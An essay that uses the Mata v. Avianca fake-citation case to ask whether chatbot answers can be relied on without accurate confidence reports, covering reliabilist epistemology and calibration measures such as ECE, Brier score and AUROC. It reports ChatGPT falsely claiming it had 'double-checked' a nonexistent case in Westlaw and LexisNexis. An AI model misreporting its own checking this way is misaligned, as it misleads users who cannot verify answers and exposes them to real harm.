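# Whether AI Answers Can Be Relied On Without Accurate Reports of Confidence

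## What a confidence report adds to an answer

Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models, which are computer programs that write text in reply to text. They answer questions about law, medicine, history and most other subjects, and people often ask them because they do not know the answer and have no easy way to find it. The model can also give a confidence report on its answer, such as a percentage, a phrase like "I'm fairly sure", or a plain yes when the user asks whether the answer is right. These reports are often inaccurate. Does a user who cannot check an answer still have good reason to rely on it? A rough form of this question came up in a New York courtroom in 2023.

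*Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (Castel, 2023) describes a lawsuit in which a lawyer relied on ChatGPT to find cases. Roberto Mata had sued the airline Avianca over a knee injury, and Avianca asked the court to dismiss the suit because he had brought it too late. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that a bankruptcy had paused the time limit. His firm's research service gave him little access to federal cases, so he asked ChatGPT, which he took to be "like a super search engine", for cases that supported his argument. It supplied them, but six of the rulings that went into the brief did not exist. A colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed and filed the brief without reading any of the cases, and in June Judge Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

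Schwartz had also asked ChatGPT whether one of the six, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, was a real case. The answer was yes, according to the exchange reproduced in KSL's *Lawyer apologizes for fake court citations from ChatGPT*. When he asked for a source, the reply was an apology for the confusion and a statement that "upon double-checking" the case "does indeed exist" and could be found on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two big commercial legal databases. ChatGPT had not double-checked the case. As the philosopher Magnus points out in *On trusting chatbots*, it had not consulted the databases and had no way of doing so.

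Schwartz gave conflicting accounts of when he asked the question and got the false assurance, so the record does not support the view that he filed in reliance on it. His first affidavit suggested that he had asked before one of his filings. A later declaration said that he asked after the court had threatened sanctions, when the cases were already in the papers, and that the reply confirmed his suspicions. Castel counted the shifting accounts as evidence of bad faith. Schwartz had also looked for *Varghese* himself and failed to find it, and the judge punished the lawyers in large part for standing by the cases after both their opponent and the court had questioned them.

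The exchange itself is not in dispute, whatever its date. A user asked directly whether an answer was right, and the reply was confident, specific and false. Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026), in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, find two separate failures. ChatGPT invented rulings without indicating that they were unverified, and when questioned directly, it did not revise or qualify its answer or decline to give one. A model that hedged its first answers better could still fail when asked about them.

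Courts have seen much more of this since. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported 712 decisions about such material worldwide, based on a database kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin. Eleven months later, according to Hicks's *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (2026), the database held more than 2,000, over 800 of them involving licensed lawyers. These figures are not an error rate, because they leave out every correct citation a chatbot has supplied and, as UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) notes, everyone who was never caught.

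The way developers build language models helps explain how a program could say it had checked something when it had not. Training has two broad stages. Developers first take a vast amount of text, including large parts of the internet, and adjust a network's numerical settings until it is good at predicting the next word. By making many such predictions in a row, the network can produce a paragraph or the text of a court ruling. In the second stage, people, other models or automatic checkers score the model's outputs, and developers adjust the network to make high-scoring kinds of output more likely. The same process produces both an answer and a remark about how certain the answer is. The remark may fit the answer, but nothing in the process guarantees that it will.

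Magnus goes further, arguing that a chatbot's expressions of timidity or confidence are "just parameters in its operation, set independently of the claims made". This claim is partly empirical, so tests can provide evidence for or against it.

### Reliance, warrant and calibration

To *rely* on an answer is to act on it or believe it without first verifying it by other means. Schwartz relied on ChatGPT for his cases. A lawyer who gets a citation from ChatGPT and then reads the ruling has used the chatbot but has not relied on it for that citation. Trust, as most philosophers use the word, also includes an expectation of something like honesty or good will, so that failure counts as a betrayal. In *Quasi-Metacognitive Machines*, Dorsch and Deroy (2024) argue that AI systems cannot merit this kind of trust and that users do not need it.

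Reliance has *warrant* when it is reasonable for a particular person, given the evidence that person has and what is at stake. It can lack warrant even when the answer is right. Karnatak and colleagues point out that a user may accept a correct output after looking at the evidence, or because the interface encourages deference, and a count of correct decisions would include both. Warrant also varies with the reader. Schwartz said in his defense that the invented cases had captions, plausible judges and detailed facts. Castel, the federal judge, read *Varghese* with some care and called its legal analysis "gibberish". The case starts as a suit over one man's death and turns into another man's complaint about an overbooked flight. An injured passenger might well miss problems that a federal judge could see.

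*Reliability* is the share of answers that a source gets right on a stated kind of question. The kind of question matters because a chatbot has no single rate. Magnus notes that the rate will differ between chatbots, topics and ways of putting the question, and that developers may alter the system between visits. Dorsch and Deroy, adapting a definition by the philosopher Alvin Goldman, add that reliability requires that a source would succeed in relevant situations that have not come up. A good past score is evidence of this, but not proof.

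*Stated confidence* is whatever the model's output conveys, in numbers or words, about how likely the answer is to be right. It is *calibrated* when, over many answers, it matches how often the model is right. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard example that answers stated with 80% confidence should be right 80% of the time. A model can be calibrated without being reliable, and the reverse is also possible. A model that is right on 60% of questions and states 60% confidence is calibrated but not very reliable. One that is right on 95% and always claims certainty is reliable but overconfident.

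### What the report is worth

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers and 900 are right. Acting on a right answer gains 1 unit, acting on a wrong one costs *L* units, and leaving an answer alone gains and costs nothing. If an answer has probability *p* of being right, acting on it yields on average

*p* − (1 − *p*)*L*,

which is above zero when *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). When a mistake costs 5 times what a success brings, the user should act only on answers with better than an 83% chance of being right. When it costs 20 times as much, the bar rises to about 95%.

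A user who knows only that the model is right nine times in ten has to treat all 1,000 answers alike. At *L* = 5, acting on all of them gains 900 and loses 500, for a net gain of 400. At *L* = 20, doing so produces a net loss of 1,100, so the user does better to act on none of them and get zero.

Suppose a calibrated report now marks 800 of the answers at 98% and the other 200 at 58%. Of the 800, 784 are right and 16 wrong; of the 200, 116 are right and 84 wrong. The total is still 900 right and 100 wrong, so the model's answers haven't improved. But at *L* = 20 the user can now act on only the 98% answers and gain 784 − 320 = 464.

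| Cost of a mistake (*L*) | Chance needed to act | Act on all 1,000 | Act on the 98% answers only | Best policy with the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | +800 | +768 | Act on all |
| 5 | 83% | +400 | +704 | Act on the 98% answers |
| 20 | 95% | −1,100 | +464 | Act on the 98% answers |
| 60 | 98.4% | −5,100 | −176 | Act on none |

The top and bottom rows show that a good report can add nothing. If mistakes do little enough harm (*L* below about 1.4), a sensible user acts on every answer, including the 58% ones, and if they do enough harm (*L* above 49), the user acts on none. Between those limits, the report changes what the user does. It adds most at *L* = 9, where acting on every answer breaks even and acting on only the 98% answers gains 640.

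If the report instead reads 98% every time, it adds nothing, because it gives the user no way to pick one answer over another. A user who believes it is harmed at *L* = 20, because a stated 98% is high enough to justify acting on every answer, and doing so loses the 1,100 that someone with no report would have known to avoid. A report that read 90% every time would be perfectly calibrated but would sort the answers no better. ChatGPT's assurances to Schwartz were similarly uninformative. When he also asked about the other cases, it replied that they too "are real", according to KSL.

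In the example, a user who sees a single answer marked 98% cannot tell from the figure whether the report is the useful one or the useless one. To gain the 464 units, the user needs some reason to think the figure is accurate, and that reason has to come from somewhere else.

### The argument against reliance

The case against relying on answers that one cannot check has three premises:

1. Reliance needs some sign that tells good answers from bad ones.
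2. For a user who cannot check, the model's own report is the only such sign.
3. Those reports are not accurate enough.

If all three hold, a user who cannot check the answers has no justification for relying on them, no matter how many happen to be right.

The demand for a sign has support in work on computation in general. Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, argue that for reliability to guide action, the person acting needs their own justification for believing the source is reliable. They add that such a justification typically depends on an institutional division of labour, which sounds more like good grounds for confidence in the source than a mark on each answer. A critic of the premise can say that a good enough record justifies relying on all of a source's answers without sorting them, just as acting on every answer is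 worthwhile at *L* = 5.

Karnatak and colleagues partly agree with the claim that the model's report is the only sign of whether an answer can be relied on. They hold that a system must make its limits visible when the user is deciding whether to rely on it, and that no strength elsewhere can make up for failing to do so. But they also require that users be able to inspect and contest the basis of an answer, so they don't think the report is the only evidence a user could have.

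Hicks describes a free tool from the Free Law Project, a nonprofit, that looks up cases by citation. It would have exposed the fake case *Varghese* in seconds. But the tool shows only whether a case exists. Checking whether the case supports the point takes a careful reading, and judging whether the argument helps the client takes a lawyer who knows the client, so a layperson soon runs out of checks. Outside checks can also go wrong. Castel attached the text of *Varghese* to his order as an exhibit, and the UNC Law Library recalls that Westlaw and Lexis initially added the full text of the fake ruling, with links to the other fake cases it cites. Both removed it within a few days.

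The broader reply to this premise is that someone else can measure a system's reliability and give the user the score, as Dorsch and Deroy recommend. They have in mind systems with a narrow task and known right answers to test against, such as a tool that scores reports of child mistreatment for the staff who screen them. The proposal may not carry over to a chatbot that will answer anything, because a chatbot's reliability varies so much from topic to topic.

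Michael and colleagues tested the accuracy of confidence reports from eleven models, all from 2024 and 2025, on six sets of questions. On average, the models reported 88% confidence in their favoured answer and were right 79% of the time. Yet accuracy rose strongly with stated confidence, which is hard to reconcile with Magnus's view that a chatbot's confidence is set independently of its claims. So a critic can reject the third premise by arguing that users can still tell good answers from bad using exaggerated reports, and can allow for the exaggeration if they know about it.

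How much that helps depends on the stakes. Subtracting nine points from a stated 98% gives 89%, which is high enough to act on at *L* = 5 but not at *L* = 20. The exaggeration was also much worse on hard questions than on easy ones, so a flat discount would correct too little on the hard ones and too much on the easy ones. Probably no single standard of "accurate enough" holds for every use.

Another objection is that people are badly calibrated too. Michael and colleagues say that human confidence also exceeds accuracy, especially on hard questions, as AI confidence does. People still rely on one another. If inaccurate confidence were enough to make reliance unwarranted, very little reliance on doctors, mechanics or colleagues would be warranted, and the argument would rule out far too much.

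One possible response is that people seldom rely on a speaker's confidence alone. A lawyer can lose a licence or be fined by a judge, which gives a client some reason to rely on the lawyer's word however sure the lawyer sounds. If that is right, the comparison with people counts more against the claim that the report is the only sign than against the claim that reports are inaccurate, and much then depends on whether anything similar gives users a reason to rely on a model's answer. People also sometimes rely on each other without good reason. LoDuca signed the brief because he believed that the work of Schwartz, a colleague of more than twenty-five years, would be reliable. But he also knew that Schwartz was unfamiliar with federal law, and Castel held that LoDuca acted in bad faith by signing without any inquiry of his own.

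## Whether a reliable source is enough

The first premise of the argument is that reliance needs some sign that distinguishes good answers from bad ones. To test this premise, suppose a model answers questions about medicines and is right 99% of the time, but never indicates how sure it is. A user who has seen no tests of the model asks about a dose and believes the correct answer it gives. Does the user have warrant for relying on that answer?

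### Justification that the believer cannot show

A well-known theory of justified belief seems to imply that a reliable source is enough. Goldman's *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979) proposed what philosophers now call process reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if the process that caused it tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman began with the fact that people already regard sight, memory and sound reasoning as good ways of forming beliefs, and wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation as bad ones. He explains this by the fact that the good ways mostly produce true beliefs, while the bad ones often produce false beliefs. A process can make some mistakes and still justify a belief, and Goldman sets no minimum success rate because he thinks the ordinary notion of justification is vague on that point.

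The believer doesn't have to be able to show any of this. Goldman gives the example of someone who learned a fact from an excellent source years ago but has forgotten where. They couldn't defend the belief if asked, but Goldman says it is still justified. Much of what people believe is probably like this.

In a footnote to *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to AI, saying that AI systems can yield justified outputs without understanding truth, so long as they reliably track it. If reliable tracking is also enough to justify the user's belief, the first premise is false, because the user needs only an accurate model.

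This result doesn't follow so easily from Goldman's own theory. He counts only what happens inside the believer's head as part of the process, so the model's accuracy doesn't count directly. The user's process is something like "believe whatever this chatbot writes", and Goldman discusses a very similar rule. If the Pope is infallible, someone who believes whatever he asserts will never form a false belief by doing so, but Goldman says we would not regard those beliefs as justified. He tentatively suggests counting only processes that can take any content as input, which excludes a rule about one particular speaker. If that is right, a rule about one particular chatbot is excluded too, however accurate the chatbot is.

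Some later reliabilists think justification can depend on things outside the believer's head. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) describes Sanford Goldberg's view that when people believe what someone tells them, their justification depends partly on how reliable the speaker's thinking was. On this view, a model's accuracy could help justify a user's belief in its answer, but only if a model can take the place of a speaker.

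Goldman adds a condition that matters a lot for chatbots. In his example, Jones has excellent reason to trust his parents, who tell him that his memories of being seven are false. They have made this up, and the memories are accurate. Jones keeps believing the memories anyway. Goldman thinks these beliefs are not justified, because Jones had evidence that should have made him give them up. So a reliable process is not enough if the believer could also have used another one that would have led him to drop the belief, such as thinking through evidence he already had.

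Many users have heard that chatbots make things up. If a moment's thought about this would lead a user to doubt an answer, then under Goldman's condition the user isn't justified in believing it, even if the model is highly reliable. Schwartz is a clear example. He had looked for *Varghese* and failed to find it, so he would have lacked justification for believing it existed even if ChatGPT had been right about every other case.

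### Norman and Truetemp

Other philosophers think that Goldman's theory is still too generous. The most famous counterexample is in BonJour's *Externalist Theories of Empirical Knowledge* (1980). Norman is a perfectly reliable clairvoyant, but he has no evidence either way about whether clairvoyance exists or whether he has it. One day he comes to believe that the President is in New York. The belief is true and comes from a reliable process, and Norman has no evidence that should make him give it up. BonJour thinks the belief is still unjustified, because Norman does not know where it came from.

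*Supplement to Lectures on BonJour's Structure of Empirical Knowledge* (Hauptli, 2013) describes a bet that BonJour uses to support this. Suppose Norman also believes, on ordinary evidence, that the Attorney General is in Chicago. If he has to bet on one of the two beliefs, BonJour says, the rational choice is the one about the Attorney General. The clairvoyant belief is at least as likely to be true, but Norman has no way of knowing that.

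The user of the silent medical model has the same problem. Whether to act on an answer depends on whether its chance of being right is high enough for the stakes. The model is 99% accurate, but the user has no estimate of that chance, so they can't use the model's accuracy to decide.

BonJour points out that an outside observer who knew about Norman's power could use him as an instrument, like a thermometer. If Norman came to believe that the President was in New York, the observer would have excellent reason to believe it too, even if Norman didn't say how confident he was. A user who has seen good tests of the medical model is in the observer's position. Without such tests, the user is in Norman's position. So if BonJour is right, a user needs some reason to think that the source is accurate, but that reason doesn't have to be a confidence rating on each answer.

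*The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (2025) makes a demand like BonJour's of the models themselves. It argues that they lack access to the reasons that justify what they pass on, and are at best "reliable transmission mechanisms" for knowledge that people have worked out. That may well be true, but a user can rely on a model that lacks those reasons, just as one can rely on a thermometer that can't justify its readings. It is enough that somebody has the reasons and that the user has grounds for thinking so.

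According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one reliabilist reply to the Norman case is that people keep rough mental lists of good and bad ways to form beliefs, and that clairvoyance resembles items on the bad list. The verdict on Norman would then reflect a low opinion of clairvoyance, not a general rule that believers need reasons to think their sources reliable. This plausibly explains people's reactions to the case, but it gives little guidance on chatbots, since people may well disagree about which list chatbots belong on.

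Hauptli also quotes an objection from the philosopher Robert Fogelin. People can tell without looking that their legs are slightly apart, and although most have no idea how they can tell, it would be odd to call them irresponsible for believing it. Fogelin seems right that there is no general duty to investigate the source of every belief. But someone who was often wrong about where their legs were would soon fall and notice the error, while a user who can't check a chatbot's answers may never notice its mistakes.

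In *Theory of Knowledge* (1990), Keith Lehrer imagines a surgeon who secretly implants a device in the head of a Mr Truetemp. The device measures the temperature and gives him accurate thoughts about it. Truetemp thinks that it is 104 degrees, and it is. He is only slightly puzzled by how often he thinks about the temperature, and he never looks at a thermometer. Lehrer says that Truetemp doesn't know that it is 104 degrees, because he has no idea whether his thoughts about the temperature are reliable. *On Mr Truetemp's Lack of Virtue* argues that the surgery has left him without curiosity and conscientiousness, through no fault of his own.

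Unlike Norman, Truetemp could easily establish a track record by comparing his thoughts with a thermometer for a week. A user can do the same with a chatbot on questions that have answers in a reference book. But the questions for which people most need a chatbot are often ones they can't look up, and success on questions they can check may not carry over to those.

Beebe (2004), in *Reliabilism, Truetemp and New Perceptual Faculties*, disputes Lehrer's verdict by drawing on studies of real people who acquired new perceptual faculties. These people normally went through a long and difficult period of adaptation, so a surgeon would have to give Truetemp all the neural circuitry and skill they built up, as well as a device under the scalp. Beebe finds that readers who realise this no longer think Truetemp's beliefs would be unjustified. If he is right, the case is weak evidence against reliabilism.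 Even so, a new chatbot user is not necessarily in as good a position, because that user lacks the skills that come from long practice with feedback.

Users can also wrongly believe that they have a track record for a source. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case by Jonathan Vogel in which a driver, Roxanne, believes whatever her fuel gauge reads. Each time she looks, she notes that the gauge reads "full" and that the tank is full, and counts this as a success. After many of these, she concludes that the gauge is reliable. She has learned nothing about its reliability, because her only evidence about the tank was the gauge. A user who says that a chatbot "has always been right so far" may have reasoned in the same way, believing each answer without ever finding out whether it was right.

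### Being recognisable as a good source

In *Knowledge and the State of Nature* (1990), the philosopher Edward Craig offers an explanation of why people care about such signs. He asks what use people in a very simple society would have had for a concept of knowledge, and answers that they needed to pick out good informants. Someone who wants to know whether a tiger is near the village needs a person who is likely enough to be right, and a way to tell who that is. A man at the top of a tree is a good choice because anyone can see that he is up there, and people up trees tend to be right about tigers. Another villager who was just as likely to be right would be no use to the inquirer if nobody could tell.

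Craig's condition applies to the informant, not to each statement the informant makes, so the man in the tree doesn't have to add that he is 95% sure. The condition also depends on what the inquirer needs. Someone deciding whether to let children out to play will want a better informant than someone who is merely curious. Karnatak and colleagues draw on Craig when they argue that users must be able to inspect the basis of a chatbot's answer. Such inspection is one way to meet his condition, but published tests of the system could be another.

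The sign also has to correlate with being right, and that correlation can weaken over time. The details that made *Varghese* look real to Schwartz used to be good evidence that a ruling was genuine, because inventing a ruling took effort and people had little reason to do it. A language model can easily produce such details for a case that never happened, so they are now weak evidence.

Craig distinguishes informants, who tell people things, from mere sources of information, from which people can work things out. A tree's rings, for example, are a mere source of information about its age. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) suggests that language models might be sources too, like reliable clocks, though it adds that some kinds of animal signalling may be a better comparison. The choice of comparison makes little difference to whether people need a sign that the source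 is reliable. Someone who reads a stopped clock at the right moment gets a true belief, but a sensible person wants some reason to think the clock is working.

A reliabilist could accept all of this as advice about choosing sources and still say that a belief from a reliable source is justified, whether or not anyone could have recognised the source as reliable. Both views may be right, because whether a belief has the right sort of cause is a different question from whether a particular person has warrant for relying on an answer. The argument against reliance is about the second question, and BonJour and Craig seem to have the stronger position on it, because a user needs some reason to think that the source is right often enough.

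### Pritchard's safety argument

If that were the whole story, a user who had seen good test results could rely on a chatbot without any sign on the individual answers. Pritchard (2026), in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, denies this. He thinks that chatbots can't be trusted in the way people can, but he also argues that they fail the lower standard that applies to cars and parachutes. The argument goes roughly as follows:

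1. Relying on something is appropriate only if the outcome one relies on it for is *safe*, meaning that it could not easily fail to happen.
2. A source can be right very often and still be unsafe, because it could easily have been wrong.
3. Generative AI is generally right, but it could easily be wrong.
4. So it is not appropriate to rely on generative AI as a source of information.

Pritchard adds that knowledge requires safety, so nobody can come to know something just by trusting a chatbot. He doesn't object to using one along with independent evidence, and he advises users to look out for errors and check its answers. That is good advice for a lawyer with access to a case database, but it doesn't help someone who can't check.

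Pritchard's main example for the first two steps is a parachute that opens 99% of the time but has a design flaw that makes it nearly fail on every jump. He says it is statistically reliable, but no one should trust it. But a 1% failure rate is already enough reason not to trust a parachute. If dying is even 1,000 times as bad as a jump is good, the parachute has to open more than 99.9% of the time to be worth using. Pritchard says jumpers carry a second parachute so that failure could not easily happen, not because the first has a low success rate. But the second parachute also makes failure much rarer. If each fails independently once in 100 jumps, both fail together once in 10,000.

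A fairer test would compare two parachutes that each fail once in a million jumps. One opens smoothly unless it has a rare manufacturing defect, and the other comes close to failing on every jump. Most people would still choose the first, but probably because they doubt that the second would be as reliable in strong wind or cold weather. A car that barely starts on a mild morning will probably not start on a freezing one. Near misses matter in these examples because they are evidence of a higher failure rate in conditions that the record doesn't cover. So safety seems to be much the same as a low error rate in the relevant cases, as long as those include cases that could easily have come up but didn't.

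Pritchard's lottery example is harder to explain away. Someone who considers the long odds can be almost certain that their ticket has lost, but most philosophers would say that they don't know it has. Someone who reads the result in a respected newspaper does know. Yet the newspaper may be wrong more often. If it misprints one result in 100,000 and the ticket had one chance in ten million, the newspaper reader was 100 times more likely to be wrong than the person who relied on the odds. Here, safety does seem to differ from a low error rate. Pritchard's explanation is that the ticket could easily have won, since only a few balls had to fall differently, while the newspaper takes care to print the right numbers.

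Hauptli describes a case of BonJour's that closely resembles the position of a chatbot user. Agatha seems to see a cup on her desk. She knows that a demon has picked her and 99 other people, and that 99 of the 100 will see a real cup and one will hallucinate. BonJour says that she doesn't know she is seeing a cup. He may be right, but if she wants a drink, it would be silly not to reach for it, since at worst she will grasp at air. If it mattered a great deal whether the cup was real, she should look for more evidence.

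Pritchard would say that Agatha can't appropriately rely on what she sees. In support, he asks the reader to imagine someone tearing up their lottery ticket because it is very unlikely to have won. Tearing up the ticket gains nothing and might cost a fortune, but going by the same odds is reasonable when deciding not to borrow money against a win. One of his own examples of everyday trust is a golfer who relies on a weather app for tomorrow's conditions. The forecast could easily be wrong, but it is still reasonable for the golfer to plan around it. Pritchard may be right that trusting a chatbot doesn't give knowledge, but this doesn't show that relying on one is always unreasonable. That depends on how likely an error is and how much harm it would do.

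His third step, that generative AI could easily be wrong, rests mainly on hallucinations, which are made-up statements that a model presents as fact. He reads them as a sign that the model is indifferent to truth. It gives true answers by default because it was trained to imitate experts, but nothing stops it from giving false ones. He also mentions that changing an image too slightly for a person to notice can make an AI system describe it wrongly.

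The works Pritchard cites for these errors date from 2019 to 2025, and he gives no error rates for any model, so his paper can't show how easily the models of late 2026 go wrong. Court decisions about invented cases keep increasing, which suggests that the problem persists, but this doesn't establish an error rate either. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* reports that some researchers think hallucination is a structural feature of generative models that can't be removed entirely. Even so, the errors could still be very rare. The rarer they become, the more Pritchard's argument depends on the lottery example, in which an outcome can be unsafe even at odds of millions to one.

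Retractions are weaker evidence than Pritchard suggests. He says that a chatbot usually retracts a false statement as soon as the user challenges it, and takes this to show that it was neither confused nor lying. But when Schwartz asked about *Varghese*, ChatGPT stood by the case. A model that retracts false statements may also retract true ones when a user objects, in which case a retraction is not evidence of anything about the first answer.

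Human experts are a problem for the argument too. Pritchard accepts that experts make mistakes, but says their mistakes are different in kind because an honest expert is trying to get things right. That difference is real, but safety depends only on how easily a source goes wrong. A tired radiologist who is trying hard could easily misread a scan. If her answers don't count as safe, hardly anyone can rely on a doctor. If they do, safety has to allow for some errors, and a sufficiently accurate model could also be safe.

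Pritchard's best reply is probably that AI errors are hard to predict. People have some idea of when an expert is likely to go wrong, such as on a hard case, late at night or outside her field, and can be more careful then. Pritchard says that generative AI produces false answers "in surprising ways". Karnatak and colleagues make a similar point about what researchers call the jagged frontier, where a model does impressively on one task and fails unexpectedly on a closely related one. If that is right, a user can know that a model is usually right and still have little idea whether a particular answer is. This part of Pritchard's argument doesn't depend on the notion of safety, and it is the part that most deserves a reply. His paper came out in August 2026, and there seems to be no published reply yet.

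### Which success rate applies

The underlying difficulty is the reference-class problem, an old problem in statistics. A success rate always belongs to a class of cases, and any single case belongs to many classes with different rates. Reliabilists have their own version, the generality problem, which Goldman noticed in his original paper. A process defined so narrowly that it happens only once must have a success rate of either 0% or 100%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Smith, who sees a maple tree outside his window on a sunny afternoon. The process behind his belief could be described as perception, vision, or seeing a maple tree in sunlight, and none of these is obviously the right description.

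A chatbot's answer about a drug dose can be grouped with all of that model's answers, or with its answers about medicine, about that drug, to questions in the same words, or from the version running that day. Suppose testers ask a model 1,000 questions about drugs and it gets 950 right. The figures below are invented, and the last column gives a rough margin of error based only on the number of questions in the row.

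| Kind of question | Questions | Right | Success rate | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 950 | 95% | ±1 point |
| Common drugs | 900 | 882 | 98% | ±1 point |
| Rare drugs | 100 | 68 | 68% | ±9 points |
| Rare drugs, by brand name | 50 | 45 | 90% | ±8 points |
| Rare drugs, by chemical name | 50 | 23 | 46% | ±14 points |

The overall 95% is correct, but it doesn't describe either common or rare drugs well. Suppose a wrong answer does 5 times as much harm as a right one does good, so that an answer is worth acting on only if its chance of being right is above 83%. A user going by the overall rate would act on every answer, while one going by the second and third rows would act only on answers about common drugs. Going by the last two rows, an answer about a rare drug also seems good enough if the question used the brand name.

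The overall rate also depends on the mix of questions in the test, so two people can find different rates for the same model without either making a mistake. A specialist who asks about rare drugs four times out of five, and uses the same mix of names as the testers, would find the model right only 74% of the time.

Narrower classes are not always better, because they contain fewer questions, as the table shows, and their rates are therefore less certain. The true rate behind the 46% figure could easily be 35% or 55%. A class that is narrowed far enough will contain only the user's own question, which no one has tested. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a proposal to keep dividing a class only as long as the divisions make a difference to the success rate. Critics reply that there may be no good stopping point, because the division that makes the most difference is the one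 between right answers and wrong ones.

In practice, people manage without a perfect answer. In an example from the same article, Henry watches his friend Geraldine sink more than 80% of her basketball shots. He can reasonably call her technique reliable without being able to describe it in any detail. This seems right for her next shot from the same spot, but if she moves back to the halfway line, Henry should stop using the 80% figure. He can see that she has moved, whereas a chatbot user often can't tell that a question is unlike the ones the model answers well.

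A source's reliability can also change over time. Weather forecasts are better than they were twenty years ago, so a success rate calculated over the whole period would be too low for today's forecasts. A developer's changes to a chatbot may also improve it overall, but not necessarily on every row of the table, and a user who relies on last year's test is using results for a different system.

A user can sometimes do without a confidence report from the model. A pharmacist who has seen the table can tell from a drug's name that it is rare and treat the answer with more suspicion. A patient who has seen only the 95% figure can reasonably rely on it if there is reason to think that their question is like the ones in the test. But a patient with an unfamiliar prescription may not know whether the drug is rare, or that it matters which of its two names they use in the question.

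## What calibration is and what it does not show

A good confidence report could help the patient with the unfamiliar prescription. If the model stated 98% confidence in its answers about common drugs and 68% in its answers about rare ones, the patient would not need to know which kind theirs was. Researchers often judge such reports by their calibration, but a perfectly calibrated model can still fail to help the patient.

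### Measures of calibration and discrimination

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, give the standard definition. Take a collection of answers, and let *C* be the stated confidence in an answer and *Z* be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Confidence is perfectly calibrated if

Pr(*Z* = 1 | *C* = *c*) = *c*

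for every level *c* that the model uses. The definition concerns groups of answers, so one wrong answer marked 98% doesn't refute it. Two in every hundred such answers ought to be wrong.

Real models never fit the definition exactly, and there are several ways of measuring how far off they are. The simplest is signed overconfidence:

overconfidence = mean stated confidence − share of answers right.

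Michael and colleagues found 88% confidence and 79% accuracy, an overconfidence of 9 points. A negative result would mean underconfidence. This measure can hide errors because those in opposite directions cancel. In one of their tests, models guessed the age at which a person would die and stated the chance that the guess was close enough. When the guess had to be within one year, the models' average confidence was 34% and their real chance of success was 10%. When it had to be within 20 years, the figures were 81% and 92%. A test with twice as many 20-year questions as one-year questions would show almost no overconfidence, even though the models were far off on both.

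Expected calibration error, or ECE, stops errors at different levels from cancelling. It sorts the answers into bins by stated confidence, such as 0–10%, 10–20% and so on, and averages the size of the gap in each bin, ignoring its direction:

ECE = Σ (*n*ᵦ / *N*) × |accuracy in bin *b* − mean confidence in bin *b*|,

where *n*ᵦ is the number of answers in bin *b* and *N* is the total. On the mixed test about ages at death, ECE would be roughly 0.16, or 16 points, if the models' reports all lay close to their averages.

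The Brier score scores each answer separately. It goes back to Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, which came from the US Weather Bureau and noted that people had been arguing about how to verify weather forecasts for more than half a century. The score is the average squared distance between the stated confidence and what happened:

Brier = (1/*N*) Σ (*cᵢ* − *zᵢ*)².

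Lower is better. A right answer marked 90% adds 0.01 to the sum, and a wrong one marked 90% adds 0.81.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule. As Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, define the term, a rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probabilities they really hold, and strictly proper if nothing else does as well. To see that the Brier score qualifies, suppose an answer has probability *p* of being right and the model states *q*. The expected score is

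*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*²
= (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The model's report affects only the first term, which is zero when *q* = *p* and positive otherwise. Some rules that look just as sensible reward inaccurate reports. If the penalty were the plain distance instead of its square, a model with a 70% chance of being right would have an expected penalty of 0.42 for reporting 70% but only 0.30 for reporting 100%.

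The second term, *p*(1 − *p*), means that the score also depends on how hard the questions are. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) points out that someone who guesses at four-option questions and states 25% confidence each time can expect a Brier score of 0.1875. This guesser is perfectly calibrated. A model that is right 90% of the time and always claims 99% is overconfident, but it scores about 0.098. The paper's statement that a lower Brier score indicates better calibration is therefore a little misleading, since a lower score may just reflect more right answers.

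None of these measures isolates discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure for that is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) explains it as the probability that a correct answer gets a higher confidence score than an incorrect one. If ties count as half,

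AUROC = Pr(*c*_right > *c*_wrong) + ½ Pr(*c*_right = *c*_wrong),

where the two answers are drawn at random from the right ones and the wrong ones. A score of 1 means that every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one, and 0.5 means that confidence is no better than a coin toss. Only the order matters, so a model that halved all its stated figures would keep the same AUROC.

### Three systems that are right nine times in ten

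Suppose three systems each answer the same 1,000 questions and get 900 right. One always reports 90% confidence and another always reports 99%. The third gives the calibrated reports from the opening example, 98% on 800 answers and 58% on the other 200.

| What the system says | Overconfidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 90% | 0 | 0 | 0.090 | 0.50 |
| Always 99% | +9 points | 0.09 | 0.098 | 0.50 |
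| 98% or 58% | 0 | 0 | 0.064 | 0.86 |

The 0.86 comes from comparing right and wrong answers in pairs. The higher figure was given to 87% of the right answers, and the lower figure to 84% of the wrong ones. The right answer therefore has the higher figure in 73% of pairs. The two answers are tied in another 25%, and counting each tie as half brings the total to 0.86.

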